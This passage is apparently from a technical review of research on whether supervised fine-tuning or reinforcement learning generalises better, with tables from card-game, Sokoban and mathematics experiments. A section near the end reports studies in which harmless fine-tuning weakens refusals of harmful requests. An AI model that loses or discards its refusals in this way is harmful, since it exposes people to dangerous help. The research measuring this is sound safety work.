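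- Calibration. The usual measure sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and 75% of them are right, that group's gap is 0.15. Ruan and colleagues used the average token probability as the confidence, which is crude for long solutions, because most of their tokens are easy to predict whether or not the answer is right.
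- Response length, together with the share of responses that finish. Accuracy among finished responses should be reported separately. If extra epochs raise only the share that finish, the model is mostly learning to stop, and it makes sense to check whether a higher token limit would bring the same gain without more training.

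## Does supervised fine-tuning memorise where reinforcement learning generalises?

Most of the overfitted models in the last section still did well on problems like those they were trained on. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, used a harder test, changing the rules of the task after training. Models trained with SFT failed this test, while those trained with RL did not. The paper's title became a slogan, but later experiments suggest that much of the difference came from the training data.

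### The card game and the navigation task

In GeneralPoints, a model receives four playing cards and must combine their values into a formula that equals 24, using each card once. The prompt states what the face cards are worth. In training, J, Q and K all count as 10. In the OOD test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of them. With the hand 1, 3, K, 6, the change works like this:

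| | Training rule | Test rule |
|---|---|---|
| Value of K | 10 | 13 |
| A correct formula | (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) = 24 | (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 = 24 |

A model that does not apply the new rule writes 10 for the king and gives the first formula, which is correct arithmetic but the wrong answer in the test. Replacing that 10 with 13 gives 33, so the model also has to find a new formula that uses a number above 10, and its training included no such numbers.

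In the second task, V-IRL, the model follows written directions along real city routes. In training, it turns by compass direction ("north", "southeast"), and in the test it must use "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right". Both tasks also have versions with images, where a second kind of test keeps the rule but changes the pictures, from black suits to red ones in the first task and from New York to nine cities around the world in V-IRL.

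Chu and colleagues first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B a round of SFT. They then trained one copy of the resulting model with more SFT on expert answers and another with RL, using the same estimated compute for both. During RL, an automatic checker scored each attempt, and the model could try again after a failure.

| OOD test | Shared checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new rule | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
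| Cards as images, new rule | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, red suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation with images, other cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The card scores count hands solved within the allowed attempts, and the scores for new directions count single steps. The last row covers 18 routes, so SFT's fall there amounts to one route and RL's gain to eleven.

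On the training rule, SFT fell clearly behind RL only in the image version of the card game, where ten further SFT runs with other settings never climbed steadily past 30%. RL's gains carried over to the new rule better in text navigation than in the text card game. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) lists RL's gain in the card game as 15.3 points on the training rule and 3.5 on the new one. In navigation, RL gained 15.0 points on the training rule and 11.0 on the new one.

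With the same compute, RL improved OOD accuracy in the card game by 0.5 points when the model had one attempt per hand and by 6.0 points when it had ten. RL also depended on the first round of SFT. Without it, the base model produced rambling answers that the checker could not score. When RL started from a badly overfitted checkpoint, it did not recover the lost accuracy.

Chu and colleagues considered whether the demonstrations had caused the drop in OOD accuracy, so they repeated SFT on sequences that included failed attempts and the checker's messages. OOD accuracy fell again, and they concluded that SFT itself was the cause. But all of these sequences still used the same values for J, Q and K.

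### A rule that never changed

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue that SFT failed because the model could fit the training data without using the rule. A model that always writes 10 for K has the same training loss as one that uses the sentence "K counts as 10". They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban demonstrations always used the move names "up", "down", "left" and "right", but the test prompts gave the moves other names, such as letters or digits.

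Lin and colleagues used a measure they call validity to separate following the rule from solving the problem. A Sokoban response is valid if it uses one of the new names, even if the move is bad. A card response is valid if it gives J, Q and K their new values and writes a legal formula. Validity was high early in SFT and then dropped quickly, so the models could follow the new rule at first, and further training stopped them from doing so.

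They then built a "fake" environment, in which the prompt states the new rule but the program scores answers by the old one. A model that ignores the prompt should score as well here as under the old rule, while one that follows it should fail. Llama solved 71% of hands under the training rule, none when J, Q and K counted as 5, and 68% in the fake environment. Qwen's corresponding Sokoban scores were 98%, 0% and 93%. Qwen was an exception in the card game. It scored 23% under the new rule and 1% in the fake environment, so ignoring the prompt cannot explain its errors.

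Qwen had learned to solve puzzles and to disregard one part of the prompt, so "memorises" is a poor word for this failure. It had trained only on six-by-six grids, yet it solved 64% of puzzles on a ten-by-ten grid, which it cannot have done by reproducing training targets.

The remedy Lin and colleagues tried was to vary that part. Each Sokoban demonstration named the moves with four random words, and the card demonstrations used several sets of values, such as 8 for every face card, or 7, 8 and 9. In other runs, CoT traces replaced the bare answers. These are Llama's results in the card game, in percent:

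| Training | Training rule | J, Q, K = 5 | J, Q, K = 11, 12, 13 | Some cards 14–19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 82 | 64 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| SFT, CoT traces | 96 | 91 | 86 | 80 | 18 |
| SFT, both | 97 | 93 | 89 | 82 | 23 |
| RL | 92 | 87 | 76 | 65 | 37 |

And these are Qwen's in Sokoban:

| Training | Training names | Letters | Random symbols | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid, two boxes |
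|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91 | 92 | 84 | 53 | 33 | 9 |
| SFT, CoT traces | 100 | 73 | 22 | 53 | 57 | 28 |
| SFT, both | 100 | 97 | 100 | 74 | 58 | 40 |
| RL | 90 | 76 | 55 | 34 | 36 | 10 |

Varied prompts taught both models to follow new rules but did not help them solve harder puzzles. They also barely helped on the test that Chu and colleagues had used, in which face cards are worth 11, 12 and 13. Llama scored only 6% on it, because the test changes both the rule and the range of numbers. Lin and colleagues write that varied prompts resolve the failures in the earlier work, but for the card game, their own table supports this only when the demonstrations include reasoning.

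CoT traces raised that score to 86% even though the prompt never varied. Perhaps working out each card's value first keeps the model attending to the rule, though Lin and colleagues do not test this. In Sokoban, the traces alone were less reliable, and Qwen scored only 22% with random symbols.

The comparison with RL is less fair than the tables suggest. Lin and colleagues took the SFT traces from a different model, Qwen3-8B, after RL on the same task. They sampled 16 responses per problem and kept the correct ones, so the SFT model was learning from the results of another model's RL. Some of the RL runs also went badly. In Sokoban, Llama reached only 43% with the training names after RL, against 99% after SFT on traces, so its poor OOD scores are weak evidence about whether RL transfers. There is also no RL run with varied prompts to compare with the best SFT run.

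A fixed prompt also cannot fully explain the original result, since the RL runs of Chu and colleagues used only one rule too. RL might be less sensitive to a fixed prompt because of its loss. Every SFT demonstration with a king raises the probability of writing 10 after K, until that probability is close to 1. RL raises the probability of tokens in attempts that score above expectation and lowers it for tokens in attempts that score below. If the model writes 10 for the king in good and bad attempts alike, the changes to that token's probability largely cancel, so the model is less likely to learn to ignore the rule.

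Keeping the model near its starting point also helps. When Lin and colleagues strongly penalised moving the weights away from their original values, Llama's scores with renamed Sokoban moves rose from 0% to between 48% and 67%, while its score with the training names fell from 92% to 77%. Even without such a penalty, RL tends to move a model less than SFT does, as the next section describes.

### Equal numbers of responses

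SFT usually trains on one response per problem, whereas RL trains on many. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested what happens when SFT gets as many. In their RL run, Qwen2.5-7B wrote eight responses to each of about 17,000 mathematics problems, roughly 138,000 in total, of which 39,623 were correct. They then built SFT datasets of various sizes for the same problems, using responses from either Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or the 7B model itself after RL. They averaged scores over twelve benchmarks outside mathematics.

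| Training | Source of the responses | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| RL | The model's own attempts | 43.8 |
| SFT, one correct response per problem | Qwen3-14B | 34.9 |
| | RL-trained model | 38.7 |
| | 70% RL-trained model, 30% Qwen3-14B | 40.1 |
| SFT, about 138,000 responses | Qwen3-14B | 36.7 |
| | RL-trained model | 43.7 |
| | 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 44.4 |

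When SFT was given as many correct responses to each problem as RL had found, it performed just below RL. Adding about 98,600 wrong responses, to match RL's total, closed the rest of the gap. This fits the results of Chandra and colleagues, whose models also learned from traces with wrong answers.

The evidence supports a tie between SFT and RL, although Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalise better. SFT's lead of 0.6 points is about one standard error of the difference, each score comes from a single training run, and on Qwen3-8B-Base the best mixture led by only 0.1 points. The RL run was also short, at about one pass through the problems, so SFT might not match a longer run.

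The gain did not come from more updates alone. One pass through the full set of responses gave higher scores outside mathematics than three passes through only the correct ones, which took nearly as much compute. It also gave higher scores than several passes through half, a quarter or an eighth of the responses. With long traces, Kopiczko and colleagues instead found that repeating a smaller set worked better, mostly because repetition helped their models finish their answers.

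To see what the extra responses contributed, Hou and colleagues had another model label the solution methods in each one. It identified 138 methods, from factoring to generating functions, most of them rare. Larger datasets contained more of the rare methods. The researchers then trained a model on data without the responses that used the rarest fifth of methods. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, this model used rare methods in 455 responses, 40 of them correct. A model trained on ordinary data from the same source used them in 550 responses, 108 of them correct. Rare methods in training therefore affect what a model does on other subjects, but these counts do not show how much of the overall gain they explain.

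The paper also offers a theoretical reason why a method's rarity might matter more for SFT than for RL. SFT matches the frequencies in its data, so a correct method that is rare there stays improbable. RL maximises expected reward, which depends only on the total probability of correct solutions, however common each one is. For a one-layer transformer after a single update, Hou and colleagues prove that RL learns every method about equally, while SFT can fail on problems that need a rare one. However, the proof assumes that RL learns from every possible answer at once, whereas in practice it learns only from the methods the model samples.

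SFT on one response per problem from the RL-trained model trailed RL by 5.1 points on average, and MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for about three quarters of that gap. The model fine-tuned on Qwen3-14B's responses scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give about 10%. A score that low probably means that the scoring program could not find an answer in most responses. Part of the apparent reasoning gap may therefore come from failures to give the answer in the expected form.

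RL also selects problems. In GRPO, the RL algorithm that Hou and colleagues used, the model writes a group of responses to each problem, and the push on response $i$ depends on its reward $r_i$ relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the problem has no effect on the weights. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attributes RL's OOD advantage in models that process images to this emphasis on problems of medium difficulty. Consistent with this, Hou and colleagues found that SFT did better outside mathematics when they kept only the 10,000 or so problems that the model had solved at least once during RL than when they used every problem for which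 they could get a response.

### An early peak and a partial recovery

Chu and colleagues compared RL with the end of a long SFT run. Jin and colleagues repeated the card game and saved checkpoints during training. Llama's accuracy under the new rule peaked at 17.5% at checkpoint 140, then declined as SFT continued to checkpoint 1,100. Loss and accuracy on held-out hands under the training rule kept improving, so the usual check for overfitting would not have revealed the decline.

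They then started RL from many different checkpoints. The table shows part of the sweep for Qwen2.5-7B:

| SFT checkpoint | New rule, before RL | New rule, after RL | Training rule, before RL | Training rule, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.7% | 16.7% | 20.1% | 20.6% |
| 400 | 15.4% | 16.7% | 32.5% | 33.3% |
| 800 | 14.1% | 19.7% | 46.6% | 47.7% |
| 1,200 | 17.5% | 12.0% | 61.1% | 60.3% |
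| 1,600 | 12.8% | 9.8% | 67.5% | 73.1% |

RL improved the model when it started from checkpoints in the middle of the SFT run and made it worse when it started from early or late ones. Its best result only matched the SFT model at checkpoint 100. Jin and colleagues describe RL as restoring what later SFT had damaged. For Llama, RL helped when the model already solved 40–80% of hands under the training rule. Outside that range, nearly all attempts get the same reward, so RL has little training signal.

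With 234 test hands, each of these scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so many of the individual differences could be noise. The "peak" is also exaggerated because it is the highest of many noisy measurements. The general pattern is more believable than any one row because it recurred with both models and with two RL algorithms.

It is less clear on ordinary benchmarks that SFT improves OOD performance before harming it. Jin and colleagues also trained Qwen models on long reasoning traces, then with RL on mathematics, and averaged their scores on six tests such as GPQA and IFEval. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average was 55.3 at its best checkpoint, 51.1 at the end of SFT and 54.6 after RL. But the individual scores they list for the best checkpoint are identical to those of the model before any SFT, so the average did not rise during SFT before it fell, and RL recovered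 most of the loss. In the card game, the base model first had to learn the answer format, which probably explains much of the early rise.

RL alone does not guarantee that a model will keep its existing performance. When Jin and colleagues trained the same model with 400 steps of RL and no SFT, its score fell from 33.9% to 15.2% on GPQA and from 74.5% to 6.5% on a safety test.

They also looked for the cause in the weights, by splitting each weight matrix into directions (singular vectors) and the strength of each direction (singular values). Restoring the strengths from an earlier checkpoint changed nothing, while restoring the directions changed performance a lot. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the strengths had hardly changed during training, so restoring the directions puts back most of the old matrix.

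### Features inside the two models

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for the difference in the models' activations, the numbers that a network computes as it reads a text. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on one set of mathematics problems, with SFT on a teacher's written solutions or with RL on final answers. In the 7B model, the two methods did about equally well in mathematics but not elsewhere:

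| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 40.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 |
| After SFT | 69.2 | 30.1 | 79.4 |
| After RL | 71.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 |

Shi and colleagues compared the models using a sparse crosscoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the activations of several models from one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If a feature matters for rebuilding the SFT model's activations but not the base model's, SFT probably introduced it. SFT produced many such features early in training and kept them, and it also dropped many of the base model's features. RL produced few new features, and the most prominent ones kept changing until late in training.

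They then searched for the features behind RL's gains. For each of five benchmarks outside mathematics, they took the questions that the RL model got right and the base model got wrong, and picked the features that were much more active in the RL model. The lists overlapped heavily, with 50 features common to all five benchmarks in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B model. Switching these features off made the RL models fail on 14–46% of the selected questions. Forcing them to a high value in the base models made those models answer 13–56% of the questions correctly.

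The high overlap suggests that RL strengthens something general, such as how the model settles on an answer. The interventions are weaker evidence, because the questions were selected so that the RL model starts at 100% and the base model at 0%. Any disturbance can therefore only lower the RL model's score and raise the base model's. On a question with four options, a base model that switched from its wrong answer to another at random would be right a third of the time. The main results include no comparison with randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone. Shi and colleagues also did not test whether SFT weakens these features, so the experiment helps explain RL's success more than SFT's failure.

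### How much of the gap belongs to the objective?

None of these experiments trained SFT and RL on the same responses, although several used the same problems.

| Comparison | Starting point | Responses for SFT | Responses for RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Same SFT checkpoint | Expert answers, one fixed rule | Own attempts, with retries |
| Lin and colleagues | Same model, but RL began after ten steps of SFT | Expert answers, or traces from another RL-trained model | Own attempts |
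| Hou and colleagues | Same base model | Equal number, from Qwen3-14B or the RL-trained model | Own attempts |
| Jin and colleagues | RL began where SFT stopped | Expert answers or long traces | Own attempts |
| Shi and colleagues | Same base model | A teacher's solutions | Own attempts |

Only two studies, by Chu and colleagues and by Hou and colleagues, tried to equalise compute, and the second did not count the compute used to generate the responses. Hou and colleagues' study is still the closest to a controlled comparison. With the SFT loss and the number of responses fixed, training on responses from the RL-trained model instead of Qwen3-14B raised the average score from 36.7 to 43.7. Replacing SFT with RL raised it only to 43.8. In that experiment, nearly all of the gap came from the responses rather than from how the two methods update the weights.

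But the responses that closed the gap came from a model that had already been through RL, as did the traces behind Lin and colleagues' best results. SFT can pass on what RL has found, but this mainly helps developers who have access to an RL-trained model. A cleaner test would be to run SFT on an equal number of correct responses from the base model before any RL. If that also matched RL, RL's advantage would come from learning from the model's own responses, and RL would be only one way of collecting them.

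The objectives do differ in how they treat a correct answer that is missing from the data. If the demonstration for 1, 3, K, 6 is (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1), SFT lowers the probability of writing × after the 6, although (10 × 3) − (6 × 1) is also 24. An RL checker gives both formulas full reward. SFT also keeps pushing the model to count every king as 10. Both effects make SFT more vulnerable to narrow data. Training on several solutions per problem and more than one rule removes much of that weakness without changing the loss.

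The original finding therefore holds under the conditions that produced it: short expert answers, a single rule and long training. Those conditions are common, for example when a company fine-tunes a model on thousands of tickets that all begin with the same instructions. Such a model may do well on new tickets but ignore a change to the instructions, and a held-out set with the old instructions would not reveal the problem.

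## What happens to skills outside the training subject?

Training on mathematics can change how well a model writes code, answers science questions and follows instructions, even when the training data contains none of these. Early comparisons found that SFT on mathematics mostly harmed other skills while RL helped them. A later study trained the same base model for longer and found large gains from SFT in coding and science.

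### Brief training on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems in three ways, two using SFT and one using RL. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote one set of solutions with long reasoning and another without, and the researchers kept only the solutions with the right answer. For RL, the model being trained made 16 attempts at each problem. SFT lasted 1.5 epochs, about as many updates as the 140 steps of RL.

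| Test | Untuned | SFT, long traces | SFT, no long reasoning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
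| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

RL improved all eight scores outside mathematics. SFT on long traces improved two and lowered six.

Some of these changes probably reflect the form of the answers more than ability. HaluEval questions require a yes or a no, so a score of 2.3%, far below guessing, suggests that the scoring program could not find an answer in most responses. The planning test, by contrast, probably overstates the improvement from SFT. The untuned model scored only 10.7% on multiple-choice questions, so it too was probably failing to answer in the expected form. That test accounts for nearly all of SFT's average gain on the four reasoning tests outside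 mathematics.

Huan and colleagues also counted the tokens in the tuned models' responses that the untuned model would have ranked differently. When the prompt asked for a job resignation email, the RL model's response had 14 such tokens and the SFT model's had 158, many of them words like "Wait" and "Alternatively". The SFT response was longer, which inflates its count, but the example shows a habit from mathematics appearing in a task that hardly needs it.

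Their audit of more than 20 published reasoning models points the same way. For each model they computed a transferability index:

$$\mathrm{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on other tasks}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}}$$

On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models in the detailed results had a negative index, while five of six RL models had a positive one. But seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, which have more instruction-following skill to lose than the base models that all the RL models started from. One pair of SFT and RL models avoids this problem because both started from Qwen3-14B-Base and learned from the same broader set of problems. The SFT model scored −57 and the RL model scored +39.

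The size of the index is also hard to interpret, because a small gain in mathematics makes it larger. In the controlled experiment, the model trained without long reasoning lost less on these tasks than the model trained on long traces, but its index was −250, compared with −41 for the other model.

### The dip and the recovery

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* also started from Qwen3-14B-Base. The researchers had Qwen3-32B write long solutions, of up to 16,384 tokens, to 20,480 mathematics problems. They kept one solution per problem, and only if its final answer passed an automatic check.

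Training for one epoch gave results much like those of Huan and colleagues. MATH500 rose from 77.8% to 90.5%, but GPQA rose by less than three points and IFEval fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. HaluEval, however, rose from 54.7% to 76.0%, which supports the idea that the earlier collapse on that test came from the scoring.

The researchers then trained for eight epochs, with three random seeds. Each epoch took 80 updates.

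| Updates | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval | Average length of GPQA responses (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 40 | 88.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 19,200 |
| 80 (one epoch) | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 160 | 93.4 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 320 | 94.9 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
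| 640 (eight epochs) | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

A quarter of the way through the first epoch, the model had lost more than half of its coding score and nearly half of its instruction-following score. Both scores later rose above their starting points, but instruction following did not do so until about the fourth epoch. Someone who tested the model after one epoch would have concluded that SFT on mathematics does little for science and damages instruction following.

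Response length helps explain the dip. By update 20, the model had learned to write long responses but not yet how to end them. Its average response to a science question was 23 times as long as before training, and many responses probably reached the 32,768-token limit before giving an answer, as happened with the one-epoch models of Kopiczko and colleagues.

The researchers also counted phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck". In wrong answers to GPQA questions, these appeared about 26 times per 1,000 tokens at update 40 and 10 times at update 640. In one example from update 40, the model reached an equation it could not solve, noted several times that it was stuck, and never tried another method. At update 640, it solved the same problem in two ways, got conflicting results, and found the mistake. The counts come from a fixed list of phrases, so they measure the model's wording, not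 how it reaches its answers.

Response length therefore roughly indicates the stage of training. If responses are very long but getting shorter, a low score outside mathematics may still recover. This only works for training on long reasoning traces, because training on solutions without the reasoning produced no comparable surge in length.

The pattern recurred with traces from another teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and with traces about programming. Skills transferred in both directions between mathematics and programming. Eight epochs on programming traces raised scores to 66.9% on LiveCodeBench and 60.3% on AIME 2024, while the main run on mathematics reached 55.1% and 66.0%, respectively.

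Instruction following did not always recover in other model families. Granite-4.1-8B fell from 7.8% to 0.2% on LiveCodeBench and then rose to 43.8%, but its IFEval score fell from 55.2% to 26.5% and recovered only to 42.3%. InternLM2.5-20B also ended lower on IFEval than it started, falling from 51.1% to 46.9%. The smallest Qwen3 model hardly benefited on any test.

### How much training is enough?

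The table gives the scores for the 640-update comparison in the section on repeated training, where the runs differed in the number of examples per update. It also includes longer runs with more aggressive learning rates, which the researchers used to find out when the model would overfit. "Decaying" means that the learning rate fell gradually towards the end of training.

| Examples | Epochs | Updates | Learning rate | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
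|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 1 | 80 | Normal, decaying | 44.3 | 42.2 | 44.6 | 54.3 |
| 20,480 | 1 | 640 | Normal, decaying | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
| 2,500 | 8 | 640 | Normal, decaying | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| 20,480 | 8 | 640 | Normal, decaying | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| 20,480 | 16 | 1,280 | Normal, decaying | 68.7 | 58.0 | 63.3 | 65.6 |
| 20,480 | 16 | 1,280 | Normal, constant | 64.7 | 54.7 | 62.3 | 60.9 |
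| 20,480 | 16 | 1,280 | Doubled, constant | 37.0 | 30.9 | 49.7 | 49.5 |

Repetition seems to matter more than the number of updates. Making eight times as many updates in a single pass raised the science score by only two points, while making eight passes through an eighth of the data raised it by another 13. The best of the 640-update runs used eight times as many examples per update as the other two, so it also took far more compute.

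Training for sixteen epochs with a decaying learning rate did no clear harm. With a constant rate, instruction following slipped late in training. Performance declined broadly only in the run where the rate was both constant and doubled. In that run, the coding score peaked at 51.3% after four epochs and then fell to 30.9%, while the average coding response grew from 14,400 to 23,300 tokens. Responses that start to lengthen again late in training are therefore a warning sign. Accuracy in mathematics also fell, so in this case an ordinary test on the training subject would have revealed the problem.

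### What the demonstrations contain

The gains also depended heavily on the training data. The researchers compared four datasets of about 20,000 demonstrations, all used for eight epochs:

- Long traces are the verified solutions described above.
- Short solutions are the final write-ups from the same responses, with the preceding reasoning cut out.
- Human solutions come from NuminaMath, a public collection. They answer the same problems but are often brief and sometimes skip steps.
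- Game traces show Qwen3-32B reasoning at length about Countdown, the game of reaching a target number with basic arithmetic.

The results for Qwen3-14B-Base are in percent:

| Training data | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Long traces | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Short solutions | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
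| Human solutions | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Game traces | 91.5 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

(One of the paper's tables gives the untuned GPQA score as 44.1%, which would make the gains slightly smaller.)

The human solutions made the model worse on all six tests, including the two in mathematics. Its coding score fell by almost half. An experiment that used only this dataset would have suggested that SFT doesn't generalise at all.

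The paper attributes the damage to low quality, but the short solutions also differ from the human ones in their source. They come from a model in the same family as the student, so their wording is probably closer to what the student would write. Chandra and colleagues found that paraphrasing human solutions without changing the reasoning made them better training data. The human solutions here may have been worse training data because of their missing steps, their unfamiliar wording or both.

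Training on traces from Countdown, a game that involves no algebra, geometry or science, raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 14.7% to 41.7%. Training on short solutions to real mathematics problems raised it only to 17.0%. The researchers conclude that the model learned procedures, such as trying an approach, checking it and backtracking, and applied them to other problems.

The game cannot have taught the model the mathematics it needed, so that knowledge must have come from pretraining. The procedures may have come from there too. If the base model had already seen written reasoning, as Olmo 3's base model had, the traces may mainly have taught it to reason at length by default. The results for InternLM2.5-20B are consistent with the idea that training on the game draws on existing knowledge. That model started out much weaker at mathematics, and training on the game traces raised its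 MATH500 score only from 53.7% to 54.5%.

Training on short solutions worked best for tasks where long reasoning helps little. The model trained this way had the highest IFEval score and the highest ratings for open-ended answers. It also gave shorter responses, averaging 1,700 tokens on GPQA, compared with 9,000 for the model trained on long traces. Some of the advantage of long traces therefore comes from the extra computation the model uses on each answer.

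### SFT against RL on the same problems

The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on the same problems, for the same 640 updates, with the same number of problems per update. They tried two versions of an extra reward for formatting the answer correctly, one that only correct answers could earn and one that wrong answers could earn too.

| Method | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
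|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on long traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| GRPO, layout reward for correct answers only | 19.7 | 44.0 | 51.2 | 70.9 | 65.9 |
| GRPO, layout reward for all answers | 17.0 | 43.1 | 49.3 | 69.4 | 69.7 |

SFT did better on every reasoning test, but the RL runs appear to have been weak. Huan and colleagues trained the same base model with RL for 140 steps on different problems, and it reached 55.7% on AIME 2024. The comparison also did not equalise compute or the number of tokens the models generated, and SFT benefited from a much stronger teacher. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* therefore does not claim that SFT is better in general, but its comparison does rule out the claim that RL always transfers better.

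### Refusing harmful requests

Safety got worse while reasoning improved. The researchers gave their models 300 harmful requests, and GPT-4.1 judged how fully each response complied. The untuned Qwen3-14B fully complied with 20.0% of the requests. After eight epochs of fine-tuning on long mathematics traces, it fully complied with 53.7%, although the training data was unrelated to harmful requests.

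After training on the short solutions, it was only 23.3%. Those solutions cover the same problems and reach the same answers in the same words, so the loss of refusals must come from the reasoning before the final solution, not from the mathematics. Two other base models showed the same pattern.

This control doesn't show which feature of the traces causes the damage. The traces are far longer than the solutions, so they give the model much more text to learn from and may change it more. The experiment used base models, which had not yet had the usual refusal training. An assistant with that training might lose more or less.

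A model can stop refusing harmful requests without losing the ability to recognise them. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes a test of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model fine-tuned with LoRA on various harmless datasets. The researchers used an unchanged probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, throughout the test. In all 15 runs, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests at the end of the request as well as it had before fine-tuning. At the point where the model starts to respond, the separation shrank to 80–89% of its original size after training on GSM8K, and to 60–70% after training on general instructions. Fine-tuning seems to have weakened the link between recognising a harmful request and acting on that recognition.

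The test provides weaker evidence about behaviour. This model already complied with 44% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning, and after training on the instruction data it almost stopped reasoning before it answered, so its answers before and after are hard to compare.

### Why RL forgets less

A fall in refusals or instruction following is a failure of retention, which researchers also call forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that the amount a model forgets depends on how far its responses to the new task have moved from those of the original model. If $p_0$ is the model before fine-tuning, $p$ is the model afterwards, and $x$ is a prompt from the new task, their measure is

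$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y p_0(y \mid x) \ln \frac{p_0(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence between the old and new models, averaged over prompts, is large when the new model gives low probability to responses that the old one often gave. A developer can compute it without any data from the old tasks.

In the card game from the last section, the hand 1, 3, K, 6 has two equally good formulas: A, (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1), and B, (10 × 3) − (6 × 1). Suppose that the original model writes A 60% of the time, B 10% of the time and a wrong formula 30% of the time. Three fine-tuned models all reach 90% accuracy:

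| Model | Formula A | Formula B | Wrong | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Mostly A | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Mostly B | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 1.61 |
| A and B in the original ratio | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The "mostly A" and "mostly B" models are equally good at the game, but the "mostly B" model has moved more than eight times as far from the starting model. SFT moves the model toward whichever formula the demonstrations use. If they mostly use B, the model's usual answer changes with no gain in accuracy.

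In RL, about six of the model's first ten attempts use A, one uses B and three are wrong. Rewarding the correct attempts reinforces A far more often than B, so the model stays close to its original preference.

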